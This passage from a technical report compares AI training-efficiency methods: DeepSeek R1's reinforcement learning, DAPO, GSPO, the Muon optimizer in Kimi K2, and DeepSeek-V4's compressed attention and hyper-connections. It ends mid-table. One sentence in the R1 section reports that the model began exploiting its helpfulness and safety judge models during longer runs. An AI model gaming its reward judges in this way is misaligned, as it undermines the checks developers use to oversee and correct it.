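Memorized answers are unlikely to explain the rise in score. V3's pre-training text runs to July 2024, after the competition, and DeepSeek admits that its filter could have missed paraphrased test questions. But the base model had already been trained on that text when it scored 15.6%, and the mathematics problems used in reinforcement learning came from competitions held before 2023.

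R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. It mixed Chinese and English, its reasoning was hard to read, and it did poorly on everyday requests. To fix this, DeepSeek started again from V3's base model and trained R1 in four stages:

1. It trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. It applied reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It used the resulting model to generate many solutions, kept the good ones, and trained the base model afresh on about 600,000 of them and 200,000 examples of other tasks.
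4. It applied reinforcement learning again, this time also using models that judged helpfulness and safety. It used these judges only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them in longer runs.

This work had little net effect on the AIME score, which fell to 59.0% after the first stage but recovered to 79.8% by the end. It improved general usefulness and programming much more.

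| Test | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.2 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7 | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 2,061 | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 48.9 | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 47.0 | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 |
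| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | not given | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because it could not easily access the model from mainland China. R1 matched o1 in mathematics and came close in contest programming, but o1 answered many more factual questions correctly, probably because its base model was stronger. R1 improved much less on real software problems than on contest problems. DeepSeek attributes this to doing little reinforcement learning on software problems, because testing software takes so long.

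### Training cost and compute

Turning V3 into R1 took 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, according to the supplement. R1-Zero accounted for 101,000 of these, R1 for 41,000 and the creation of training data for 5,000. At $2 an hour, the total is $294,000. This figure excludes the $5.6 million cost of training V3 and the preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model.

In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the extra training cost about $1 million and that R1-Zero's share took 6 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek had not yet published the number of answers per step, which was 512, so Epoch AI assumed 65,536 based on an earlier DeepSeek paper. It warned that this assumption was the largest uncertainty in its estimate.

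Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, including V3's pre-training, which is probably slightly too high. Even if the chips worked as fast as in V3's pre-training, 147,000 more chip-hours would add less than 2 × 10²³ FLOP to V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴, for a total of about 3.5 × 10²⁴.

The compute figure for o1 is much less reliable. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times as much as for R1, but calls it a "speculative guesstimate". The figure assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that post-training took relatively little compute. OpenAI has confirmed neither assumption, and GPT-4o's training compute is also an outside estimate. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has published no absolute figures for its reasoning training, and that Epoch AI used R1 as a guide when it tried to estimate them. An estimate guided by R1 can't show whether OpenAI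 or DeepSeek was more efficient.

The tenfold difference, if real, comes mostly from the base models, because pre-training makes up most of both totals. It therefore doesn't show which company got more out of reinforcement learning, and neither do prices. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1 and DeepSeek charged $2.20 for R1, but Epoch AI attributes most of that gap to OpenAI's profit margin.

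### How much reasoning training is worth

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the general gain from reasoning training in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). They fitted a curve relating the pre-training compute of OpenAI's models to their benchmark scores, then used it to estimate how much pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Dividing that by the compute GPT-4o actually used gave a gain of about 9× on GPQA Diamond. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, their central estimate was about 10×, with a range of 1× to 100×.

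This is a very large gain for a single innovation, several times the 2× to 2.5× from a mixture of experts. But part of it comes from using more compute each time the model answers. Ho and Berg could separate this part from the effect of better training in one case, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking. The two contributed about equally, so a 10× gain would be roughly 3× from each. Extended thinking multiplied the number of output tokens by 10 to 20. A developer with few chips can therefore use less compute for training, but will need more chips to serve its users.

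The gain is also uneven. About a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, and the largest gains were in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

They give no figure for DeepSeek, because it had released too few models to fit a curve to and had already trained V3 on outputs from an early version of R1. But R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, up from V3's 39.2%, using about 5% more chip time, which suggests that DeepSeek's gain was also large. OpenAI deserves most of the credit for that gain, because it had shown four months earlier that reinforcement learning worked at this scale.

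### ByteDance's DAPO

DeepSeek published much more than OpenAI had, but its first report on R1 left out details that other developers needed. Researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong tried plain GRPO on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and reached only 30% on the AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47% with the same base model. In March 2025 the researchers published *DAPO*, a set of corrections that raised the score to 50%, along with their code and data.

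| Change, added in this order | Problem it addresses | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | Sound reasoning is penalized for its length | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | Answers become nearly identical | 38 |
| Penalize overlong answers gradually | The penalty at the limit is abrupt | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | Tokens in long answers count for less | 42 |
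| Skip questions with all answers right or all wrong | Such questions teach the model nothing | 50 |

DAPO's last change is to replace questions that the model answers correctly all 16 times, drawing others until the batch is full. Every reward for such a question equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question adds nothing to training. This happens more often as the model improves, so without the change a growing share of each batch would be wasted.

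To help unlikely tokens, DAPO loosens clipping, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1, so unusual reasoning steps have little chance to become more common. DAPO raises the upper limit to 28%. DeepSeek seems to have known about this problem already, since Guo and colleagues later reported a clip setting of 10 for R1, rather than the usual 0.2 (20%), and warned that low values hurt performance. DAPO was therefore probably in part a rediscovery of details DeepSeek had not yet published.

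DAPO needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek's run on the same base model. The step count leaves out the extra answers that DAPO generates and discards, so this doesn't show a 2× efficiency gain. The gain in each row of the table also depends on the changes made before it, so the last change might have added fewer than eight points if it had come first.

Outside evidence is mainly about training stability. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that many reinforcement learning methods stop improving early or get worse with more compute. In its experiments, a version of DAPO with a raised clip limit could train for about 5,000 GPU hours, and CISPO, a method from MiniMax, for about 7,000.

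### Alibaba's GSPO

Alibaba's Qwen team addressed a different fault in GRPO. Developers use each large batch of answers for several updates, so by the later updates the model has changed since it wrote them. GRPO corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) argues that this correction is valid only when averaged over many samples, but GRPO has just one sample at each position. The weights therefore add noise, which builds up over long answers and can make the model collapse irreversibly.

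Mixture-of-experts models make the problem worse. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same answer changed after a single update, so token probabilities fluctuated. Alibaba had been recording the original choice of experts and forcing the model to reuse it, which took extra memory and communication.

GSPO uses a single ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. If the probability of one token doubles and that of another halves, GRPO weights them by 2 and 0.5, while GSPO gives both a weight of 1. With this change, training stayed stable without the workaround. GSPO also beat GRPO in training accuracy and on benchmarks at equal compute, but Zheng and colleagues show this advantage only as curves for one 30-billion-parameter model and do not express it as an efficiency gain. Alibaba used GSPO for its Qwen3 models.

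Later work casts some doubt on their explanation. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the new weights on the same Qwen model but kept GSPO's clipping of whole answers, and the learning curves mostly overlapped, so the clipping may be what helps. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) adds that treating all tokens alike hides which of them made an answer succeed, and that GSPO's tight clipping can slow learning. GSPO also returns to giving tokens in long answers less weight, which DAPO had treated as a fault, so the gains from the two methods probably can't simply be added together. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of training agents over several stages, still uses GSPO throughout because it is stable.

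### Reproduction and original work

With R1, DeepSeek quickly reproduced OpenAI's o1 result, partly using its own methods. Epoch AI compares such cases to the four-minute mile: once one laboratory succeeds, the others know the goal is achievable and work towards it. Several developers followed o1 within months, so DeepSeek's speed was impressive but not unique. DeepSeek also had a head start because V3 was already a strong, cheap base model, and Epoch AI considers building such a model most of the difficulty.

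DeepSeek developed GRPO itself and published it in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. With R1-Zero, DeepSeek also gave the first detailed public account of a large model learning to reason without human-written examples, though OpenAI may have known privately that this was possible. Huan Sun, an AI researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, thinks R1 may have inspired almost all the reinforcement learning work on language models in 2025.

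GRPO, DAPO and GSPO probably improve efficiency much less than reasoning training itself, which gave a gain of roughly 10×. They make that training cheaper and more reliable, but nobody has shown that any of them gives a further 10× gain. Despite OpenAI's secrecy, DeepSeek matched o1's mathematics scores in only about four months. But by April 2025, OpenAI had released o3, which it had trained with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1.

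## Kimi K2 and the Muon optimizer

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025, six months after R1. It is an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32.6 billion of them active, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Pre-training therefore took about 6 × (32.6 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) = 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴.

Moonshot trained K2 with a version of Muon, an optimizer that American researchers published in 2024. According to Moonshot, Muon cuts the compute needed for pre-training roughly in half. Several outside groups have since retested Muon, so there is much better evidence on this claim than on most efficiency gains Chinese developers report.

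### How Muon differs from AdamW

Training repeatedly computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which each parameter should move to reduce the prediction error. The optimizer turns gradients into changes to the parameters. For years nearly everyone used AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each parameter w: one of its gradient (m) and one of the gradient's square (v). Leaving out small corrections, each step is

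w ← w − η × m/√v − η × λ × w

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Dividing by √v makes the steps similar in size for parameters with large and small gradients. The last term, weight decay, pulls every parameter slightly towards zero.

AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, but most of a model's parameters belong to matrices that work as a unit. An update to a matrix is a combination of independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Usually a few directions are much stronger than the rest, so the matrix changes mostly along those. Muon keeps the directions but makes their strengths about equal, which is called orthogonalizing the update.

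Computing the directions exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with a procedure called Newton-Schulz iteration. It scales the update matrix down to a standard size, calls the result X, and applies this formula five times:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

Each application changes every singular value s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. After five applications, singular values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01 become 0.68, 0.71 and 0.70. The procedure needs only matrix multiplications, which AI chips do very quickly.

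In Moonshot's version, the full rule for a matrix W with A rows and B columns is

M ← μM + G

O ← Newton-Schulz(M)

W ← W − η(0.2 × √max(A, B) × O + λW)

G is the gradient, and M is a running total of gradients in which older ones fade at a rate set by μ. Muon stores only M, which has one number per parameter, while AdamW stores two. AdamW still updates the parameters that Muon doesn't suit, such as those that represent the vocabulary.

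### Moonshot's claim of half the compute

Muon became known through a public contest to train a small model to the level of GPT-2 as fast as possible. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) reported in *Muon* that models trained with it learned over 30% more from the same data, while training time rose by less than 3%. Muon improved the contest's speed record by a factor of 1.35, but the model had only 124 million parameters.

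*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su et al., 2025) describes how Moonshot adapted Muon to larger models. At first, Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as Moonshot trained bigger models on more text, because some weights grew too large for 16-bit arithmetic to represent accurately. Adding weight decay fixed this. Muon's updates were also too small for large matrices and too large for small ones, so Moonshot multiplied each update by 0.2√max(A, B), where A and B are the matrix's dimensions. The square root corrects for the matrix's shape, and the 0.2 makes the updates about as large as AdamW's, so developers can reuse settings already tuned for AdamW.

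They then trained models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters using each optimizer and fitted curves relating prediction error L to training compute C:

Muon: L = 2.506 × C^(−0.052)

AdamW: L = 2.608 × C^(−0.054)

From these curves they concluded that Muon needs about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same error, a gain of 1.9×.

But AdamW's error falls slightly faster as compute grows, so Muon's gain should shrink with scale. K2 took about 8,700 times as much compute as the largest model in these tests. If Muon needed 52% as much compute as AdamW to reach the same error at the top of the tested range, extrapolating the two curves gives about 74% at K2's scale, a gain of only 1.4×. The extrapolation is very long, and rounding in the exponents alone could put the gain anywhere from 1.1× to 1.6×.

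Moonshot also used Muon to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and compared it with a version trained with AdamW after 1.2 trillion tokens. Moonlight scored 37.2 on the programming test HumanEval, against 29.3 for the AdamW version, and 19.8 against 16.1 on MATH. The two were nearly equal on MMLU (60.4 and 60.2), and Moonlight was two points worse on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. Both models were still partway through training, and the ranking of optimizers can change near the end, when developers lower the learning rate.

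### Keeping a trillion-parameter run stable

Muon caused a new problem in larger models. The logits, which attention computes by comparing queries with keys, grew too large. In a trial run of a 53-billion-parameter model, the largest logits soon passed 1,000, according to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). Logits that large usually make training unstable and can ruin a run. Moonshot saw this more often with Muon than with AdamW. A common remedy is to normalize the queries and keys, but K2 can't use it because its attention method, DeepSeek's latent attention, never computes the full keys when the model generates text.

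Moonshot solved this by shrinking the weights that produce the queries and keys. After each update, the training program checks the largest logit S in each attention head. If S is above 100, the program multiplies that head's query and key weights by √(100/S) each, which multiplies the logits by 100/S. If S is 400, for example, it halves both sets of weights, and the largest logit returns to 100. All heads share the key that carries position information, so the program leaves that key unchanged and applies the whole reduction to the matching query. Moonshot calls Muon with this addition MuonClip. In K2's run, the logits hit the limit early and fell below it by themselves after about 30% of training, and the prediction error never spiked.

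K2 therefore shows that Muon can work at this scale, but we don't know how much compute Muon saved because Moonshot didn't train a second K2 with AdamW. K2 solved 65.8% of SWE-bench Verified problems, while the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 solved 38.8%. Much of that difference probably comes from K2's post-training, which used many synthetic examples of tool use.

Moonshot changed the pre-training in other ways too. K2 has 384 experts per layer, up from 256 in V3, and still uses eight for each token. In Moonshot's small-scale tests, this change reduced the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 1.15. Moonshot also had a model rewrite some of the training text. In one experiment, a model trained once on ten rewritten versions of the text scored 28.9% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 23.8% for a model trained ten times on the original.

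### Stanford's retest

The most careful independent test came two months after K2. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues at Stanford (2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers. They trained models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. An earlier study had found that this amount makes the best use of compute.

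They tuned every optimizer separately. For AdamW, they tuned eight settings, including the learning rate, weight decay and batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update). They varied one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the error, and repeated this until no change helped. This took too much compute for the largest models, so they predicted the best settings for those from the smaller ones. To measure an optimizer's gain, they calculated how many tokens AdamW would have needed to reach the same error.

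No optimizer beat AdamW by more than about 1.4×. Muon's gain fell from roughly 1.3–1.4× for the smallest models to 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon no longer did better on benchmarks, averaging 66.98 on ten tests against AdamW's 67.15. A scaling law fitted to the results predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

It is unclear why Moonshot found a much larger gain at about the same size. Moonshot had searched for good AdamW settings and reused them for Muon, which should have favoured AdamW if anything. Wen and colleagues criticize shared settings because even similar optimizers can need very different ones. Their own search also covered more settings. Most likely, Moonshot's AdamW baseline could still have been better, but neither paper tests this directly.

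### Tests on larger models in 2026

Later work makes the prediction for 7 billion parameters look too pessimistic. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the shrinking gain to how weight decay controls the size of the weights. The researchers instead hold the overall size of each weight matrix constant and make every update a fixed fraction of that size. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon was again about 10% more efficient than AdamW, but Muon with this change was 20% to 30% more efficient, and the advantage grew with longer training. The modified Muon also beat AdamW in an 8-billion-parameter model, though the researchers chose the settings for that comparison by hand.

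Nvidia ran the largest retest of Muon, reported in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026). It trained one mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters (3 billion active) on 3 trillion tokens, and another with 72 billion parameters (8 billion active) on 1 trillion tokens. Each run used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a sixtieth of K2's compute.

| Test | 30B, AdamW | 30B, Muon | 72B, AdamW | 72B, Muon (double batch size) |
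|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.5 | 58.2 | 57.5 | 59.6 |
| Programming (average) | 62.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics (average) | 79.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Common sense (average) | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

Muon matched or beat AdamW on everything except mathematics in the larger model. Khona and colleagues matched the size of Muon's updates to AdamW's instead of tuning each optimizer fully, so this comparison is less strict than Stanford's. They also don't say how much compute Muon saved.

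Muon's clearest advantage was with large batches. AdamW got worse when the batch grew beyond 25 million tokens, while Muon still trained well at two or three times that size. This probably mattered to Moonshot, which trained K2 with batches of 67 million tokens. A developer can spread a larger batch over more chips and finish training sooner, but this doesn't reduce the FLOP used. With AdamW, Moonshot could have used smaller batches and taken longer to train K2.

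Muon's extra arithmetic can also cancel out its advantage. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on small models. Muon did better in every comparison at equal data, but AdamW did better on language models at equal training time, because the Muon step took more than half of that time. Poorly chosen settings also hurt Muon's performance more than AdamW's. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a similar problem with diffusion transformers, a type of model used to generate images, at sizes up to 15 billion parameters. Muon learned more per step, but AdamW reached the same intermediate error sooner.

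This is less of a concern for a model like K2, because orthogonalizing a matrix takes the same amount of computation whatever the batch size, so it becomes a small part of each step when the batch is very large. *Dion* (2025) cites a theoretical overhead of 0.5% for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, but notes that the available software would exceed that because it repeats some of the work on many chips. When NVIDIA trained K2's architecture on 256 of its newer chips, Muon was only very slightly slower than AdamW.

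### Why published gains are too large

Many other optimizers have done worse than Muon in retests. Wen and colleagues list nine methods besides Muon whose inventors claimed gains over AdamW, most of them 2×. Several of the inventors compared their method with AdamW using the training recipe from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The learning rate in that recipe is far too low for a model with 100 million parameters, and correcting it makes AdamW up to 2× more efficient. An inventor who tunes a new method but copies the baseline's settings from an old paper can therefore find a 2× gain even if the method is no better. The inventors of SOAP tuned their baseline separately and claimed 1.4×, the closest of these claims to what Wen and colleagues measured.

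*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) gives an especially clear example with a variant of Muon that reduces weight decay as training goes on. With the same settings, the variant was 1.52× as efficient as ordinary Muon. After Xin tuned both, it was 1.03× as efficient.

Most researchers can only afford to test optimizers on small models, which is another source of error. A gain that shrinks with scale, as Muon's did in Stanford's tests, will look too large in a small test. A small test can also understate a gain that grows with scale. The small advantage that remained after Xin's tuning grew with model size, although the largest model had only 15 million active parameters.

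Undertuned baselines are also one reason gains from different papers don't multiply. Suppose a model takes 4 units of compute to train with a badly tuned AdamW, 2 with a well-tuned one, and 1.8 with a new optimizer. The optimizer's inventor, using the bad baseline, reports a gain of 2.2×. A developer whose AdamW is already well tuned might expect to need only 0.9 units, but will actually need 1.8.

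Improvements can also overlap when the baseline is good. NAdamW is a version of AdamW with Nesterov momentum, which changes how the optimizer uses past gradients. In the Stanford tests at 1.2 billion parameters, it was about as efficient as Muon, and both had gains of roughly 1.1×. Muon in those tests also used Nesterov momentum, so multiplying the two gains would count part of the improvement twice. For the same reason, one can't multiply Moonshot's 1.9× for Muon by its 1.15× for extra experts and conclude that K2's recipe was 2.2× better than V3's. Moonshot measured the first gain on dense models and the second on mixtures of experts already trained with Muon.

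### How much Kimi K2 gained

Muon probably gave K2 an efficiency gain of about 1.1× to 1.4×. The low end is Stanford's result at 1.2 billion parameters, and the high end is the extrapolation from Moonshot's curves. Nvidia's tests make it unlikely that the advantage disappears in large models, but nobody has published a fully tuned comparison near K2's scale. At the historical rate of 3× a year, a gain of this size equals one to four months of progress, while the 1.9× Moonshot reported would equal about seven.

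Moonshot deserves only part of the credit for this gain, because Jordan and colleagues invented Muon. Moonshot made it work in much larger models, and did so before most developers had adopted it. In September 2025 the Stanford group still described K2 as the notable exception among large models for using Muon. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), DeepSeek has since used Muon to pre-train V4, and Xin reports that Microsoft used it for MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. PyTorch, the software library that most AI researchers use, now includes Muon and offers Moonshot's way of scaling the updates as an alternative to Jordan's.

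## DeepSeek-V4 and cheaper processing of long texts

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, sixteen months after V3. V4 comes in two sizes, both open-weight mixtures of experts. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. Both can handle texts of up to a million tokens. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), reports that at that length V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor V3.2, and 10% as much KV cache. These are savings in running the model. DeepSeek also changed how it trains its models, but the gain from that is harder to measure.

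### Why long texts are expensive

Standard attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text doubles the attention computation per token and quadruples it for the whole text. Epoch AI estimated that at about 5,000 tokens, attention in V3 takes as much arithmetic as the rest of the model, so at a million tokens it would take about 200 times as much as the rest. The KV cache also grows with the text. V3 stores 70 KB per token, so a single million-token conversation would take up 70 GB of the 80 GB of memory on an H800 chip.

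Reasoning models generate text long enough to require a lot of computation, even when the question is short. Agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line, accumulate text even faster. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face explains in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that the result of every tool call is added to the text, and every later token has to attend to it.

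### Sparse attention in V3.2

DeepSeek first reduced this cost in V3.2, which it released experimentally in September 2025 and in final form that December. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small component called an indexer, which scores how relevant each earlier token s is to the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ × max(0, qⱼ · kₛ)

Each indexer head j compares its query qⱼ with the earlier token's key kₛ and treats a negative match as zero. The weight wⱼ sets how much that head counts toward the token's score. The model then applies ordinary attention to only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, about one in 63 for a text of 128,000 tokens. The indexer still scores every earlier token, so the total work grows with the square of the length, but scoring a token takes far less arithmetic than applying attention to it.

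DeepSeek built V3.2 from V3.1, an updated V3. It trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to imitate the existing attention, then trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens with sparse attention. DeepSeek gave the experimental V3.2 the same post-training as V3.1, so the two can be compared more directly than most models. They did about equally well on standard benchmarks. In outside tests on long texts, V3.2 scored four points higher on AA-LCR and also did better on Fiction.liveBench. Skipping most of the text therefore seems to do little harm, although the extra training could have hidden a small loss.

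### V4's two kinds of compressed attention

In V4, DeepSeek also shortened the list of entries that the indexer has to search. Most of the model's layers alternate between two mechanisms:

- Compressed sparse attention merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry, using a weighted average with learned weights. An indexer then picks the best 1,024 entries in V4-Pro, or 512 in V4-Flash.
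- Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry. It has no indexer, because the list is short enough for the model to read all of it.

In both kinds of layer, the model also reads the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. It does this because nearby tokens usually matter most, and because a token can't use the compressed entry for its own block, which would include later tokens.

For a text of one million tokens, the counts per layer are:

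| Type of layer | Entries the indexer scores | Entries attention reads |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | none | 1,000,000 |
| V3.2, sparse | 1,000,000 | 2,048 |
| V4-Pro, compressed sparse | 250,000 | 1,024 + 128 = 1,152 |
| V4-Pro, heavily compressed | none | 7,812 + 128 = 7,940 |

V4-Pro's saving over V3.2 comes from the indexer. V3.2 scores a million entries in each of its 61 layers, or 61 million in total, while V4-Pro scores 250,000 in each of about 30 layers, or 7.5 million. The saving doesn't come from reading fewer entries, since a V4-Pro layer reads about 4,600 on average, more than twice as many as a V3.2 layer.

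A rough count of operations reproduces DeepSeek's 27%. Reading an entry takes about 280,000 operations in V3.2 and 260,000 in V4-Pro. Scoring one takes about 16,000, assuming that V3.2's indexer is the same size as V4's. The rest of the model takes about two operations per active parameter. The totals, in billions of operations per generated token, are:

| Length of text | V3 (standard attention) | V3.2 | V4-Pro | V4-Pro relative to V3.2 |
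|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 210 | 117 | 110 | 94% |
| 128,000 tokens | 2,250 | 237 | 132 | 56% |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 17,100 | 1,110 | 295 | 27% |

At a million tokens, V3.2's sparse attention had already cut the work about 15-fold, and V4 cut it by nearly another factor of four.

Compression makes the cache smaller. V4-Pro stores one entry per four tokens in half its layers and one per 128 in the other half. This averages about 0.13 entries per token in each layer, compared with one in V3.2. Slightly smaller entries and lower-precision storage bring the cache down to 10% of V3.2's. DeepSeek also reports a figure of 2%, but this is relative to a much weaker baseline, grouped-query attention with 16-bit numbers.

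### Ordinary lengths, speed and recall

For a conversation of a few thousand tokens, V4-Pro saves little computation compared with V3.2. It has a third more active parameters, which offsets most of the savings on attention, and it needs slightly more computation than V3.2 for very short texts. DeepSeek gives less weight to low-precision operations. By that measure, V4-Pro would need perhaps 80% as much computation as V3.2 at 8,000 tokens, but the result at a million tokens would barely change. V4-Flash needs only about a quarter as much computation as V3.2 at 8,000 tokens, mainly because it is a smaller model.

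Hugging Face infers from DeepSeek's count of operations that V4-Pro runs faster than V3.2 on the same hardware, but it did not time the models.

The recall scores for V4 also come from DeepSeek. On MRCR, which tests whether a model can find the right passage among similar ones in a long conversation, V4-Pro scored 83.5, compared with 76.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The three models ranked in the same order on CorpusQA, a more realistic test. V4-Pro can process a million tokens cheaply, but it uses them much less reliably than shorter texts. In DeepSeek's breakdown of the MRCR results by length, accuracy with eight similar passages stays above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens and falls to 0.59 at a million. Although DeepSeek labels the scores on both tests as results for a million tokens, the 83.5 is therefore probably an average over many lengths.

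DeepSeek has since simplified the design. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), released in September, drops heavily compressed attention and lets several layers share one set of stored entries. It keeps 890 bytes per token permanently in the chip's memory, about a quarter as much as V4-Flash. A million tokens therefore take 0.9 GB, while V3 would have needed 70 GB. Computation per token rises by only a quarter when the text grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

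### Manifold-constrained hyper-connections

V4's other new component changes how layers pass information to one another. In a standard transformer, each layer F adds its output to a running list of numbers x, called the residual stream:

x ← x + F(x)

At ByteDance, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, replaced this with several parallel streams, usually four. If X is the matrix that holds all the streams, the update becomes

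X ← BX + C × F(AX)

A combines the streams into one input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output among the streams, and B mixes the streams with one another. The model learns these weights in training. They add almost no arithmetic, because the layer still works on an input of the usual size. In ByteDance's test, a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model learned 1.8 times as fast with hyper-connections as without.

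The method became unstable in larger models. An early layer's output to the streams passes through B at every later layer, so small amplifications multiply. If each pass amplified a signal by 7%, 120 passes would amplify it more than 3,000-fold. DeepSeek's *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports peak amplification of about 3,000-fold in a 27-billion-parameter model, whose training loss suddenly jumped after about 12,000 training steps.

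They solve this by allowing only matrices B that have no negative entries and whose rows and columns each sum to 1. With two streams, for example, B could have the rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing can't amplify the signal. Multiplying two such matrices gives another one, so the guarantee holds through any number of layers. To enforce the rule, the program makes every entry positive, then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The resulting sums are only approximately 1, but peak amplification fell to about 1.6.

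The constrained version ended training with a loss 0.021 below that of the standard design. It scored 63.4 on MMLU and 26.0 on MATH, compared with 59.0 and 22.0 for the standard design, but took 6.7% longer to train. Unconstrained hyper-connections had similar scores, 63.0 and 26.4, so the constraint's main benefit was to make training stable.

Researchers outside DeepSeek have reproduced the gain, but their results don't support DeepSeek's explanation for it. In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 30-billion-parameter models and found that DeepSeek's method raised the average score on fourteen benchmarks from 59.3 to 62.9. When they removed the mixing and kept only the learned reading and writing, the average was 62.8 and the loss was the same. In 15-billion-parameter models, the standard design averaged 52.4 on five benchmarks, compared with 55.4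 for no mixing, 55.0 for constrained mixing and 56.2 for unconstrained mixing. The constraint seems to remove the benefit of mixing along with the danger. This is consistent with *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026), which reports that the constrained matrices collapse towards no mixing.

In DeepSeek's own ablation, mixing had accounted for 0.022 of a 0.027 reduction in loss, but DeepSeek tested the unconstrained version. The design without mixing may even be more stable. When Zhang and colleagues trained a 230-billion-parameter model at ten times the usual learning rate, gradients spiked with DeepSeek's method but stayed bounded without mixing.

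In the 30-billion-parameter test, the loss fell from 1.579 to 1.561. On the scaling curve that Moonshot fitted for Muon, the same proportional reduction would take about 1.25× as much compute. Zhang and colleagues measured 7% to 27% extra training time, with the least for the widest models, so the net gain for a large model is probably a little under 1.2×. That is useful but far below ByteDance's 1.8×, and most of the credit belongs to ByteDance's original idea.

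### How much training efficiency improved

DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens and V4-Pro on 33 trillion, using Muon for most of the parameters. Pre-training therefore took

V4-Flash: 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (32 × 10¹²) = 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

V4-Pro: 6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) = 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴. The 944 billion tokens of sparse training add 0.2 × 10²⁴, so V3.2 took at least 3.5 × 10²⁴.

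| Base model | Pre-training FLOP | MMLU-Pro | SimpleQA Verified | HumanEval | MATH | LongBench-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
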